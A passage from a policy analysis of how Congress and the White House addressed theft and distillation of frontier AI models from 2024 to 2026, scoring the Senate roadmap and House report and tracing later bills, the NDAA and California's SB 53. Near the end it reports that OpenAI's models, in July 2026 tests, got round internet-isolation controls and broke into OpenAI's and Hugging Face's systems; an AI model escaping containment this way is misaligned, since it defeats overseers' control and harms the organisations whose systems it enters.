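| Roadmap: classification | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 3 | |
| Gladstone: safeguards, then licensing (March 2024) | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 5 | Both |
| RAND: security levels (May 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 5 | House report (interim study: both) |
| Future of Life Institute: secure chips (June 2024) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 4½ | House report |
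| Biden's memorandum (October 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 5½ | House report |

The roadmap's items all score 3 or lower, and the proposals from outside Congress all score 4½ or higher. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by half a point. But closing the gap between the roadmap's highest-scoring item and the lowest-scoring outside proposal would take three such changes, all in the same direction.

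### Scoring the security standards

The row for the roadmap's "physical and cyber security standards" shows how the scoring works.

The Senate roadmap names neither an asset nor an attacker, so it scores 0 on both. A generous scorer might allow half a point for "physical", but the word could apply to a standard for a company's building entrance as well as to one for the room that holds its model weights.

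The Senate roadmap's recommendations get ½ for who must act, because they addressed "the relevant committees" without naming them. At least four Senate committees had a claim. Commerce oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for government and industry. Homeland Security oversees the cybersecurity agency CISA, Banking handles export controls, and Intelligence deals with foreign spying. Each could reasonably have left the job to another. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and urged the committees to work together, but did not put one in charge.

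The action also gets ½, because "support efforts" is vague, though the passage does point towards a finished set of standards. The standard itself gets 0, because the senators neither chose an existing one nor picked a body to write a new one. They set no deadline. They wanted money for NIST, including funds to clear a maintenance backlog in its buildings, but tied none of it to security standards. They also suggested using federal procurement to support such work, which earns ½ for enforcement.

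### What raised and lowered the other scores

Classification was the most drastic of the four roadmap ideas and also the most specific, mainly because the senators borrowed an existing legal model, Restricted Data, that a committee could copy. The ISAC item was the least specific because "AI risks" could mean anything from espionage to biased hiring software.

The House report is not in the table, but its passage on open models comes close to the subject. The House AI Task Force report explains what weights are and notes that anyone who has them can operate the model. According to Kudrin and colleagues, it also lists faster AI development by adversaries among the risks of publishing weights. The report thus recognizes what a foreign rival would gain from having an American model's weights, but it discusses this only for developers who give the weights away, although a thief would gain the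 same thing.

RAND loses a full point on enforcement because it left that to others, and half a point on the standard because it said its lists were not a standard. Gladstone scores highest on enforcement because the regulator it proposes could refuse to license training. The Future of Life Institute gets full marks on the standard because an inspector can check whether a chip has the required features.

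Biden's memorandum has the highest total because a president can assign tasks to named officials and set deadlines. But it set no security level for labs and imposed no duties on them, so its score doesn't mean it made any lab safer. The totals also count all seven parts equally, although a licensing rule would affect a lab much more than a deadline for an intelligence review.

A recommendation can also be specific in a few sentences. The July 2023 promise by seven AI companies to protect unreleased model weights is that short, and it would score 4 although it set no deadline or penalty. It had been public for ten months when the senators published their roadmap.

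### How critics received the two documents

Many critics called the roadmap vague, but almost none of them were discussing lab security. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 responses by the day after the roadmap's release. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society called it "a warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. Nicole Gill of the advocacy group Accountable Tech thought it was concrete about industry's priorities but vague about inequality, elections and the climate. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a stalling tactic and said a list of proposals could not replace enforceable law.

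Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix. The terms "theft" and "model weights" do not appear in it.

Maya Wiley, who heads a coalition of civil rights groups, complained that the roadmap was "scant on details", according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. She wanted it to include protections against "defective and harmful AI". Model theft is a different problem, since a stolen model need not be defective.

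Some people liked the lack of detail. In *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), the libertarian magazine *Reason* described the roadmap as "full of aspirations and empty of much actual content" and expressed relief that it imposed no rules on AI companies.

Only one of the 20 responses discussed controlling exports of AI or treating it like nuclear secrets. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, opposed both as answers to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Frazier that she was "really encouraged" to see export controls in the roadmap. The two ideas are the roadmap items with the highest scores in the table. Two comments are not much evidence, but people can more easily support or oppose a proposal when they can picture what it would do.

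The House report got a warmer reception. Iyer and Hendrix collected 15 reactions, and none mentioned lab security or model theft. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the report "precisely outlines what to regulate, who should regulate it, and how". The report does none of this for lab security, though his description may be fair for some of its chapters. Kate Brennan of AI Now found few meaningful recommendations in its 253 pages. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety rules, praised the report's support for standards, evaluations and research but did not ask for anything on theft.

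One of the 15 did mention theft. Courtney Radsch, who works on journalism policy, warned that Congress was letting an industry "based on theft" establish itself, referring to AI companies that train on publishers' work without permission.

The House report has a chapter on national security, but press coverage of it also focused on other subjects. The Washington Times (2024) led with the chapter's call for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. The members were fairly specific on that subject, urging the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings.

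Neither collection discusses lab security, partly because of who contributed. Seven people appear in both collections, and most of the others came from civil rights groups, consumer groups and technology think tanks. Neither collection includes a frontier AI company or a cybersecurity specialist. Advocacy groups also tend to write about harm to the people they represent. The theft of model weights has no obvious group of victims, and the company that loses the weights has good reasons to keep quiet.

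Unusually, the Future of Life Institute responded to each of the roadmap's security items in June 2024. But Roll Call reported that 460 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. With so many other requests, members of Congress faced little public pressure to say more about theft.

### A guide for committees

Schumer defended the roadmap by saying it should "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, Roll Call reported. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy who had briefed the senators, had her own criticisms but made a similar point, calling the roadmap a guidance document. She thought the group probably could not have advanced particular bills in an election year.

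This justifies part of the gap, because committees have the staff and legal authority to choose a standard, set a budget and design penalties. It would be unfair to expect all that from four senators writing about the whole of AI. But the roadmap should at least name the asset, the attacker, who must act and what they must do. On those four points, its items on security standards and the ISAC each score 1 out of 4, export controls score 1½ and classification scores 2. RAND and Biden's memorandum both score 4.

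The defence also depends on committees having time to fill in the details. Schumer hoped for bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year, according to Frazier. That left about seven months, with an election during that time. A committee that first had to work out what needed protecting, and from whom, would have had less time to draft a bill.

### The House's incremental approach

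The House members had a different explanation. According to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024), the two main ideas in their report were regulating by sector and taking small steps. The trade association NetChoice noted with approval Obernolte's remark that it would be "foolish to assume that we know enough about AI" to finish regulating it with one big bill. In a statement published in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Lieu called the report "only the first step" and said that the members "don't know what we don't know".

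That humility is sensible, but small steps don't require vague wording, and they are usually easier to specify than large ones. For example, "Continue the survey of how developers protect their weights" would have been a specific and very incremental recommendation.

The preference for regulating by sector probably explains more. Under that approach, health regulators handle AI in medicine and financial regulators handle AI in banks. Nobody regulates frontier labs as a sector, so a report organised by sector can easily pass over their security without any member deciding to leave it out. The members may also have seen theft as an old problem. Castro praised them for concentrating on new risks that existing law didn't handle well, and stealing trade secrets was already a crime.

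The House report's approach to harm is also poorly suited to theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology, praised the Task Force's members for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that they mostly proposed to deal with harm after it happened. She was concerned about children and consumers, but the objection is even stronger for model weights, because a developer cannot recover stolen weights.

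The House AI Task Force report could have included a recommendation on lab security without departing from its own principles. The Ding case and the break-in at OpenAI, both public by December 2024, were examples of demonstrable harm.

### Consensus and secrecy

General wording also makes agreement easier. The four senators set out to find where the two parties agreed, and the House task force needed support from 24 members. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* that the roadmap's open questions were a sign of "profound uncertainty and lack of consensus" about how to govern AI.

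People disagreed on related questions. Some wanted licences for frontier models, and others thought licences would wreck the industry. A strict rule on protecting weights could also have threatened developers who publish theirs. But none of the written statements from the December 2023 forums argued against protecting labs from theft. The parties could probably have agreed on what to protect and from whom, and left open whether the rules should be compulsory.

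The Senate roadmap uses noncommittal verbs such as "consider" and "explore", but it can still be specific about what committees should consider. For example, it asks them to "consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring", which names the practice without committing anyone to a ban. A request to consider legislation protecting the weights of frontier models from foreign intelligence services would have been no more binding.

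Secrecy might explain why the roadmap describes no attacks, since the senators could not publish details of any they heard about at the classified briefing in 2023. But it would not explain the rest of the silence, because the companies had already named model weights as something to protect in their public promise to the White House.

A common way to combine public instructions with secret details is to put the details in a classified annex, as Congress does with its intelligence bills. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, yet its public part alone scores higher than anything else in the table.

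### Where the senators were exact

Parts of the Senate roadmap are precise, so it is hard to argue that a roadmap had to be general. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, and they cited six bills by number. One of these, S. 2330, would make clear that small businesses could use a particular federal loan programme to pay for software and cloud computing. The roadmap gives more detail on how a small firm might finance its software than on how a frontier lab should protect its model.

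Most of these specifics came from other people's work. FedScoop traced the $32 billion to the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose proposal would have doubled federal research spending at the time. Other members of Congress had already written the numbered bills. The roadmap's recommendations were general where the four senators would have had to draft the details themselves.

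This explanation is more convincing than indifference to security, but it only partly excuses the senators, because they also had material to borrow on lab security. Besides the companies' promise, they could have used the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, Gladstone's plan, or the list of attackers in RAND's interim study. None of these was a bill, so adapting them would have taken some work, but probably not much.

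### What a modest recommendation could have said

Most of RAND's measures would have been out of place in either document. A plan that also covers farming and copyright has no room for that much technical detail, and few legislators are qualified to choose between ways of encrypting a computer's memory. Technical rules also go out of date. Congress usually handles this by setting a goal and telling an agency to write the details.

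The goal itself does belong in such a document, and it doesn't go out of date nearly as fast. In May 2024 the senators could have written something like this:

> By the end of the year, the Commerce Committee should draft a bill that gives NIST twelve months to write a voluntary standard for protecting the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The standard should cover criminal gangs, insiders and foreign intelligence services. Developers of these models should tell BIS each year whether they meet it.

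This recommendation would score 6 out of 7. It loses half a point because NIST would still have to write the standard, and another half because there is no penalty for failing to meet it. It would not require anyone to get a licence or any company to buy anything. The threshold and the reports to BIS would have built on Biden's 2023 executive order.

The proposal has obvious weaknesses, but it is specific enough that a committee could have debated them at its first meeting. The phrase "physical and cyber security standards" is too vague for that. A voluntary standard can end up describing what companies already do. BIS would have trouble spotting a false answer without inspections, and NIST would need advice from the intelligence agencies about the strongest attackers. Algorithmic secrets and distillation would need separate treatment.

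By December the House could have gone a little further and asked NIST to start from RAND's levels. It could also have recommended writing the reporting duty in Biden's order into law. That would have been awkward for the Republican half of the task force, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, as Kudrin and colleagues noted, and Trump had just won the election. But the advocacy group Alliance for the Future expected the new administration to shift AI policy towards national security, supply chains and energy. Republican members could have supported a short reporting rule about Chinese theft on those grounds and still let the rest of the order be repealed.

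## Bills, laws and executive action on model theft, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump ended the requirement that developers report how they guarded their weights, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. Anyone could download its weights. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. R1 probably did more than either of the 2024 documents to interest Congress in the theft of American AI. But it drew attention mainly to distillation, because that is what American companies accused DeepSeek of.

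### DeepSeek and the hearing of May 2025

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. In late 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed that accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's were extracting unusual amounts of data. Jensen described these allegations to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025, in *Protecting Our Edge*, and explained why they were hard to address under the law. Copyright generally requires a human author, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. Training on those answers, known as distillation, reproduces a model's abilities without copying its code, so OpenAI's clearest complaint was that DeepSeek had broken its terms of service.

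Jensen, a defence researcher at the think tank CSIS, said training R1 cost as little as $6 million. This is misleading, because DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, and not its earlier research. Even so, many people in Washington took the low figure as a sign that China could cheaply copy what American companies had spent billions to develop.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, blamed China's speed partly on stolen intellectual property and gave DeepSeek as an example. A month earlier, the House Select Committee on China had concluded that DeepSeek staff infiltrated American models and broke companies' terms of service. The Chinese embassy called the committee's claims groundless.

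The witnesses' proposals went beyond distillation. Nicholas Andersen, a cyber official in the first Trump administration, suggested treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, like power grids and banks, which would let the government consider minimum cybersecurity requirements for them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University wanted more voluntary cooperation, in which intelligence agencies warn AI companies about state hackers. Jensen also favoured critical infrastructure status and proposed offering tax credits for better security, criminalising intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms, and, in extreme cases, sabotaging stolen technology through covert operations.

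Gladstone, the company whose 2024 plan proposed licensing frontier models, had by then interviewed lab staff, intelligence officers and hackers and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the labs, according to The Washington Times. This conclusion is more alarming than Gladstone's 2024 finding but just as hard for outsiders to check.

Jensen's testimony does not mention the roadmap or the House report. Andersen's proposal went beyond the roadmap, since the senators had asked about AI used in critical infrastructure and had not suggested that the labs themselves should count as critical infrastructure.

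Some people drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, that the American lead was now small enough for one theft to erase it. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited estimates that China was seven to ten months behind and warned about models that American labs used internally but had not released. A thief could take one of these models, distil it into smaller ones on his own computers, and run those on the weaker chips that China can buy. Better checks on customer accounts would not prevent this, because the thief would not need an account.

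### An export control that never took effect

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule was mostly about chips, but it would also have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to most countries. It exempted published weights.

The rule was close to the framework on export controls for powerful AI that the senators had asked committees for, although an agency wrote it. It would also have required companies to secure models they stored or trained overseas. The Cipher Brief article urged the new administration to consider keeping something similar.

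The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Nvidia had criticized the rule as overreach, and Jensen had told the House subcommittee six days earlier that such controls harmed American companies while doing little to slow China. Their objections mainly concerned chips, but the department announced no replacement for the rule's security conditions on weights. Within four months of taking office, the administration had ended both federal rules that directly addressed how companies guard their weights.

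### The AI Security Playbook bill

Two Republicans, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the first bill devoted to AI lab security on 11 June 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. LaHood cited China's targeting of American AI as his reason for the bill, according to Smith's *House Bill to Address AI Security Vulnerabilities to Safeguard American Innovation* (2025).

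The playbook would have to cover:

- weaknesses in advanced AI data centres and at the leading developers
- the components and research insights that would help a thief most
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
- any levels of security that would require substantial government involvement
- how the government would get involved, including a description of a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment

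The bill defines theft broadly, covering weights, model designs and "core algorithmic insights", whether the attacker hacks a lab, recruits an insider or exploits "public interfaces", which includes distillation. The attackers it covers are states and other well-resourced groups. On the seven-part test for specific recommendations, the bill would score 5½, about as high as President Biden's October 2024 memorandum. It loses points mainly on enforcement, because it would impose no requirements on AI companies.

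Most of the bill's content seems to come from outside Congress. The NSA would have to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure AI models against states, a description that fits RAND. RAND also argued that the highest level of security would need government help. The hypothetical project in the bill resembles the government-run AGI effort that Aschenbrenner predicted.

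The bill covers AI that would pose a "grave national security threat if acquired or stolen", wording that may come from the Senate roadmap. The roadmap described AI that would pose a "grave risk to national security" if an adversary acquired it. Both phrases are common in national security writing, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. The senators wanted a way to classify such systems, while the bill calls for a study of how to protect them.

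The bill did not become law on its own. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in January 2026. Senators introduced a version on 19 November 2025 that asked the NSA for "guidance" instead of strategies, according to AIP's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). By then Congress was close to passing a shorter measure related to both bills.

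### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six weeks after the playbook bill. A short passage on protecting commercial and government AI, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls it "essential" to address security risks to American AI companies, their staff and their intellectual property. The passage recommends only that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and CAISI, an AI testing centre at NIST, help leading developers defend themselves against hackers and insiders.

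This is more specific than the roadmap's "physical and cyber security standards" because it names agencies, developers and two kinds of attacker. But it has no deadline or budget, does not specify what the agencies should do for the companies, and does not mention model weights.

The plan is stricter about data centres for military and intelligence use. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop, and several agencies are to write technical standards for them. The plan doesn't apply those standards to the places where companies train and store their commercial models, though a lab could adopt them for its own buildings and might have to use a centre that met them to run its models on classified data.

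The link with 2024 is easier to trace for the information-sharing centre. While the Action Plan was being prepared, the Cipher Brief article urged the government to encourage an AI-ISAC and said that the Senate working group had "already endorsed" it. That overstated the senators' position, since they had only asked whether one was needed. The Action Plan then recommended creating one, about fourteen months after the roadmap had raised the question.

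The plan also directed the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute information on foreign frontier AI projects, which was part of what Hannas and Chang had asked the senators for in 2023. It firmly supported open models, directing agencies to encourage their use and leaving developers to decide whether to publish weights.

### What Congress enacted in December 2025

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, a year after the House task force published its report. Section 6601 of the act is the first federal statute aimed specifically at the theft of AI by foreign states. The previous year's act gave the NSA's AI Security Center a legal basis, and Section 6601 added security guidance to its duties. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) contains the text, which shows how much of the playbook bill became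 law.

| | Playbook bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other groups with large resources | States |
| Threats | Theft, including distillation | Theft and sabotage |
| Model weights | Named | Not named |
| Government-run AI project | NSA must describe one | Not mentioned |
| Contact with AI developers | Required | Optional |
| Deadline | First report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
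| Public version | Required | At the NSA director's discretion |
| Duties for AI companies | None | None |

The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the points in its supply chain or development that would help a foreign state, and then publish ways to protect it. The section improves on the playbook bill by including sabotage. It also drops the bill's most contentious part, the study of when government would have to get involved in AI development. Even voluntary guidance from the NSA could be valuable, because the agency knows more than any company about how states break into networks. But the section sets no deadline and requires no report, so Congress will find it harder to notice if the work is slow or superficial.

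A separate part of the act comes close to the roadmap's idea of using procurement to support security standards. Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and these will become requirements in the relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. The Secretary of Defense must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). An AI lab that sells to the Pentagon will therefore face binding rules. However, the standards are meant to reduce risks to the department from the AI it uses, so they may not cover a lab's unreleased models. The senators' procurement idea would have left the same gap.

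Section 1532 of the act bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, naming DeepSeek as an example, and section 6604 orders intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, Legis1 reported. Both sections protect government data from DeepSeek, but they would not have made it harder for the company to copy an American model.

### The White House memo on distillation

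In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could look like those of busy customers. A company that checks accounts one at a time could easily miss such a campaign, so defenders look for accounts that behave alike.

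In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The campaigns used proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

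In the memo, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to tell American AI companies about distillation attempts and who was behind them, help the companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese labs.

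The first three commitments could help defenders fairly quickly. The last is as noncommittal as anything in the roadmap. IAPS, a think tank that had called for government intervention in March, asked in *AI Distillation Attacks* for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy linking distillation to China's access to advanced chips. That link matters because a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not put any Chinese lab on its export blacklist for distillation as of October 2026.

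### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026, eight days before the memo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, linked the bill and the memo to that committee's finding that China was deliberately trying to steal AI models.

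Despite its title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is about distillation. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get round access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as many coordinated accounts asking about the same ability. Training that the model's owner permits does not count.

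The bill's definition of a model extraction attack would not cover Chinese hackers who broke into an American lab, copied the weights of its best model and ran them in Beijing, because they would not have queried the lab's service or trained another model. The bill's opening statement mentions the acquisition of weights "through model extraction attacks", but the working definition is about queries. The Congressional Budget Office describes the amended bill more broadly, as covering foreign entities that "illicitly access technical characteristics" of American models. Even under that description, the entity must aim to build or improve another model, so a thief who only used the stolen one would not be covered.

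A reasonable explanation for this narrow focus is that stealing weights is already a crime, and a law that took effect in 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal important American trade secrets. Distillation was the legal gap Jensen had described. The bill would make distillation, which had mostly been a breach of contract, grounds for sanctions. Sanctions are milder than the criminal law Jensen wanted but easier to apply to companies in China.

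The government would have 180 days to assess who had carried out such attacks and who had sold them the accounts. It would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. Three consequences could follow for a company that had attacked American models:

- Officials would vote on adding it to the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign buyers who need a licence for American technology.
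- The president could freeze its property in the United States and block Americans from dealing with it.
- Anyone who broke those sanctions would face the usual penalties, which for deliberate violations go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Under a literal reading of the Entity List provision in the introduced version, the vote covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete. A Chinese lab that stopped its attacks by then would escape the vote, though the president could still sanction it. This may be a drafting mistake, or it may be meant to give attackers a reason to stop. Just Security defends the president's discretion over sanctions on similar grounds, arguing that the government can bargain with sanctions it has threatened but not yet imposed.

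CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five additional employees, and that its sanctions would affect very few people or companies. Just Security reported that industry groups worry more about the bill's indirect effects. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and full sanctions on a Chinese lab would raise awkward questions for American firms that have built products on its free models.

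The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October two other House members, the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, had proposed an AI Cyber Defense Act that would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation by attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan argued that China could stay six to twelve months behind at 5 to 10 percent of the cost (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which is difficult because developers also use distillation legitimately. The bill is similar to a standard the senators could have requested in 2024, but it would protect models only from customers who misuse them, not from intruders who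 steal them.

### The broader AI bills, the September accord and California

In 2026 members of Congress also proposed three broad measures on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Their main provisions cover testing and release, and none had become law by 4 December.

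The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it is unlikely to hold labs to a particular level of security. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could presumably consider security, but only at the point of release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might well notice poor security. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but that probably wouldn't cover a stolen model that followed the thief's instructions.

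Hansen reported that during OpenAI's internal tests in July 2026, its models got round the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). An isolated network helps with both containment, which means keeping a model in, and lab security, which mostly means keeping intruders out. Hansen treats the incident as a reason to pass H.R. 8283, but the argument is weak because the bill deals with foreign customers and would not have contained OpenAI's models.

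AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to protect model weights. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover security against theft, the audits could give the public its first independent evidence of how well labs protect their models.

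The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models might also contain security conditions, but the public could not check. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). It was also unclear which models the framework covered.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than Congress has by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The phrase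 "unreleased model weights" also appears in the companies' 2023 promise to the White House, which is a likelier source for the wording than either congressional document.

Like Biden's reporting duty, SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by promising little. But companies must publish their promises, which lets customers and journalists compare them. The duty to report incidents is weaker than it looks because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that provision.

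### The fiscal 2027 defence and intelligence bills

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that spies were targeting American AI labs and that US agencies had not kept up, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That month, the committee approved a fiscal 2027 intelligence authorization bill whose priorities include AI and counterintelligence, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

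The defence authorization bill for 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Under the House version, the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information would be extended through 2035 instead of for a few months at a time (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Labs would benefit because their lawyers would no longer have to wonder whether the protection was about to lapse. Just Security had thought Congress might also add H.R. 8283 to the bill.

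As of 30 November 2026, neither the executive branch nor Congress had taken responsibility for how well the labs protect themselves. On that date, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should stop treating lab security as "a private business decision".

### What became of the 2024 recommendations

The table tracks the roadmap's recommendations most relevant to foreign access to American models. It omits funding requests and passages on other subjects, such as trade policy and American cyber operations.

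| Recommendation | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap: "physical and cyber security standards" | Enacted in part | Congress ordered standards for AI the Pentagon uses and voluntary NSA guidance against theft |
| Roadmap: an ISAC for AI | Proposed | The Action Plan recommended one, but it had no launch date in February 2026 |
| Roadmap: export controls on powerful AI | Issued, then withdrawn | BIS controlled weights in a January 2025 rule and dropped it in May; officials applied similar limits to some models in 2026 |
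| Roadmap: new export-control powers | Proposed | A House committee approved several bills in April 2026 |
| Roadmap: security features on chips | Proposed | The Chip Security Act of 2025 would require chips to verify their location |
| Roadmap: classifying powerful AI | Dropped | No bill took it up, and Congress left the study of a secure government project out of the 2025 law |

The export-control bills included one that would give the government ten years to bring cases over violations and another that would speed up changes to the Entity List, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). These two bills would help BIS punish smugglers and blacklist companies, but neither they nor the location checks in the chip bill would give a lab much direct protection.

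Only the ISAC has a documented connection to the roadmap, through the Cipher Brief article. The wording of the Pentagon's security standards closely resembles the senators' wording, but "physical" and "cyber" are the obvious words for such standards. RAND's research is a better explanation for the playbook bill than the roadmap is, and the accusations against Chinese labs are a better explanation for H.R. 8283. There is even less reason to think the House report influenced the laws on theft, since it made no recommendation on the subject that a later bill could have borrowed.
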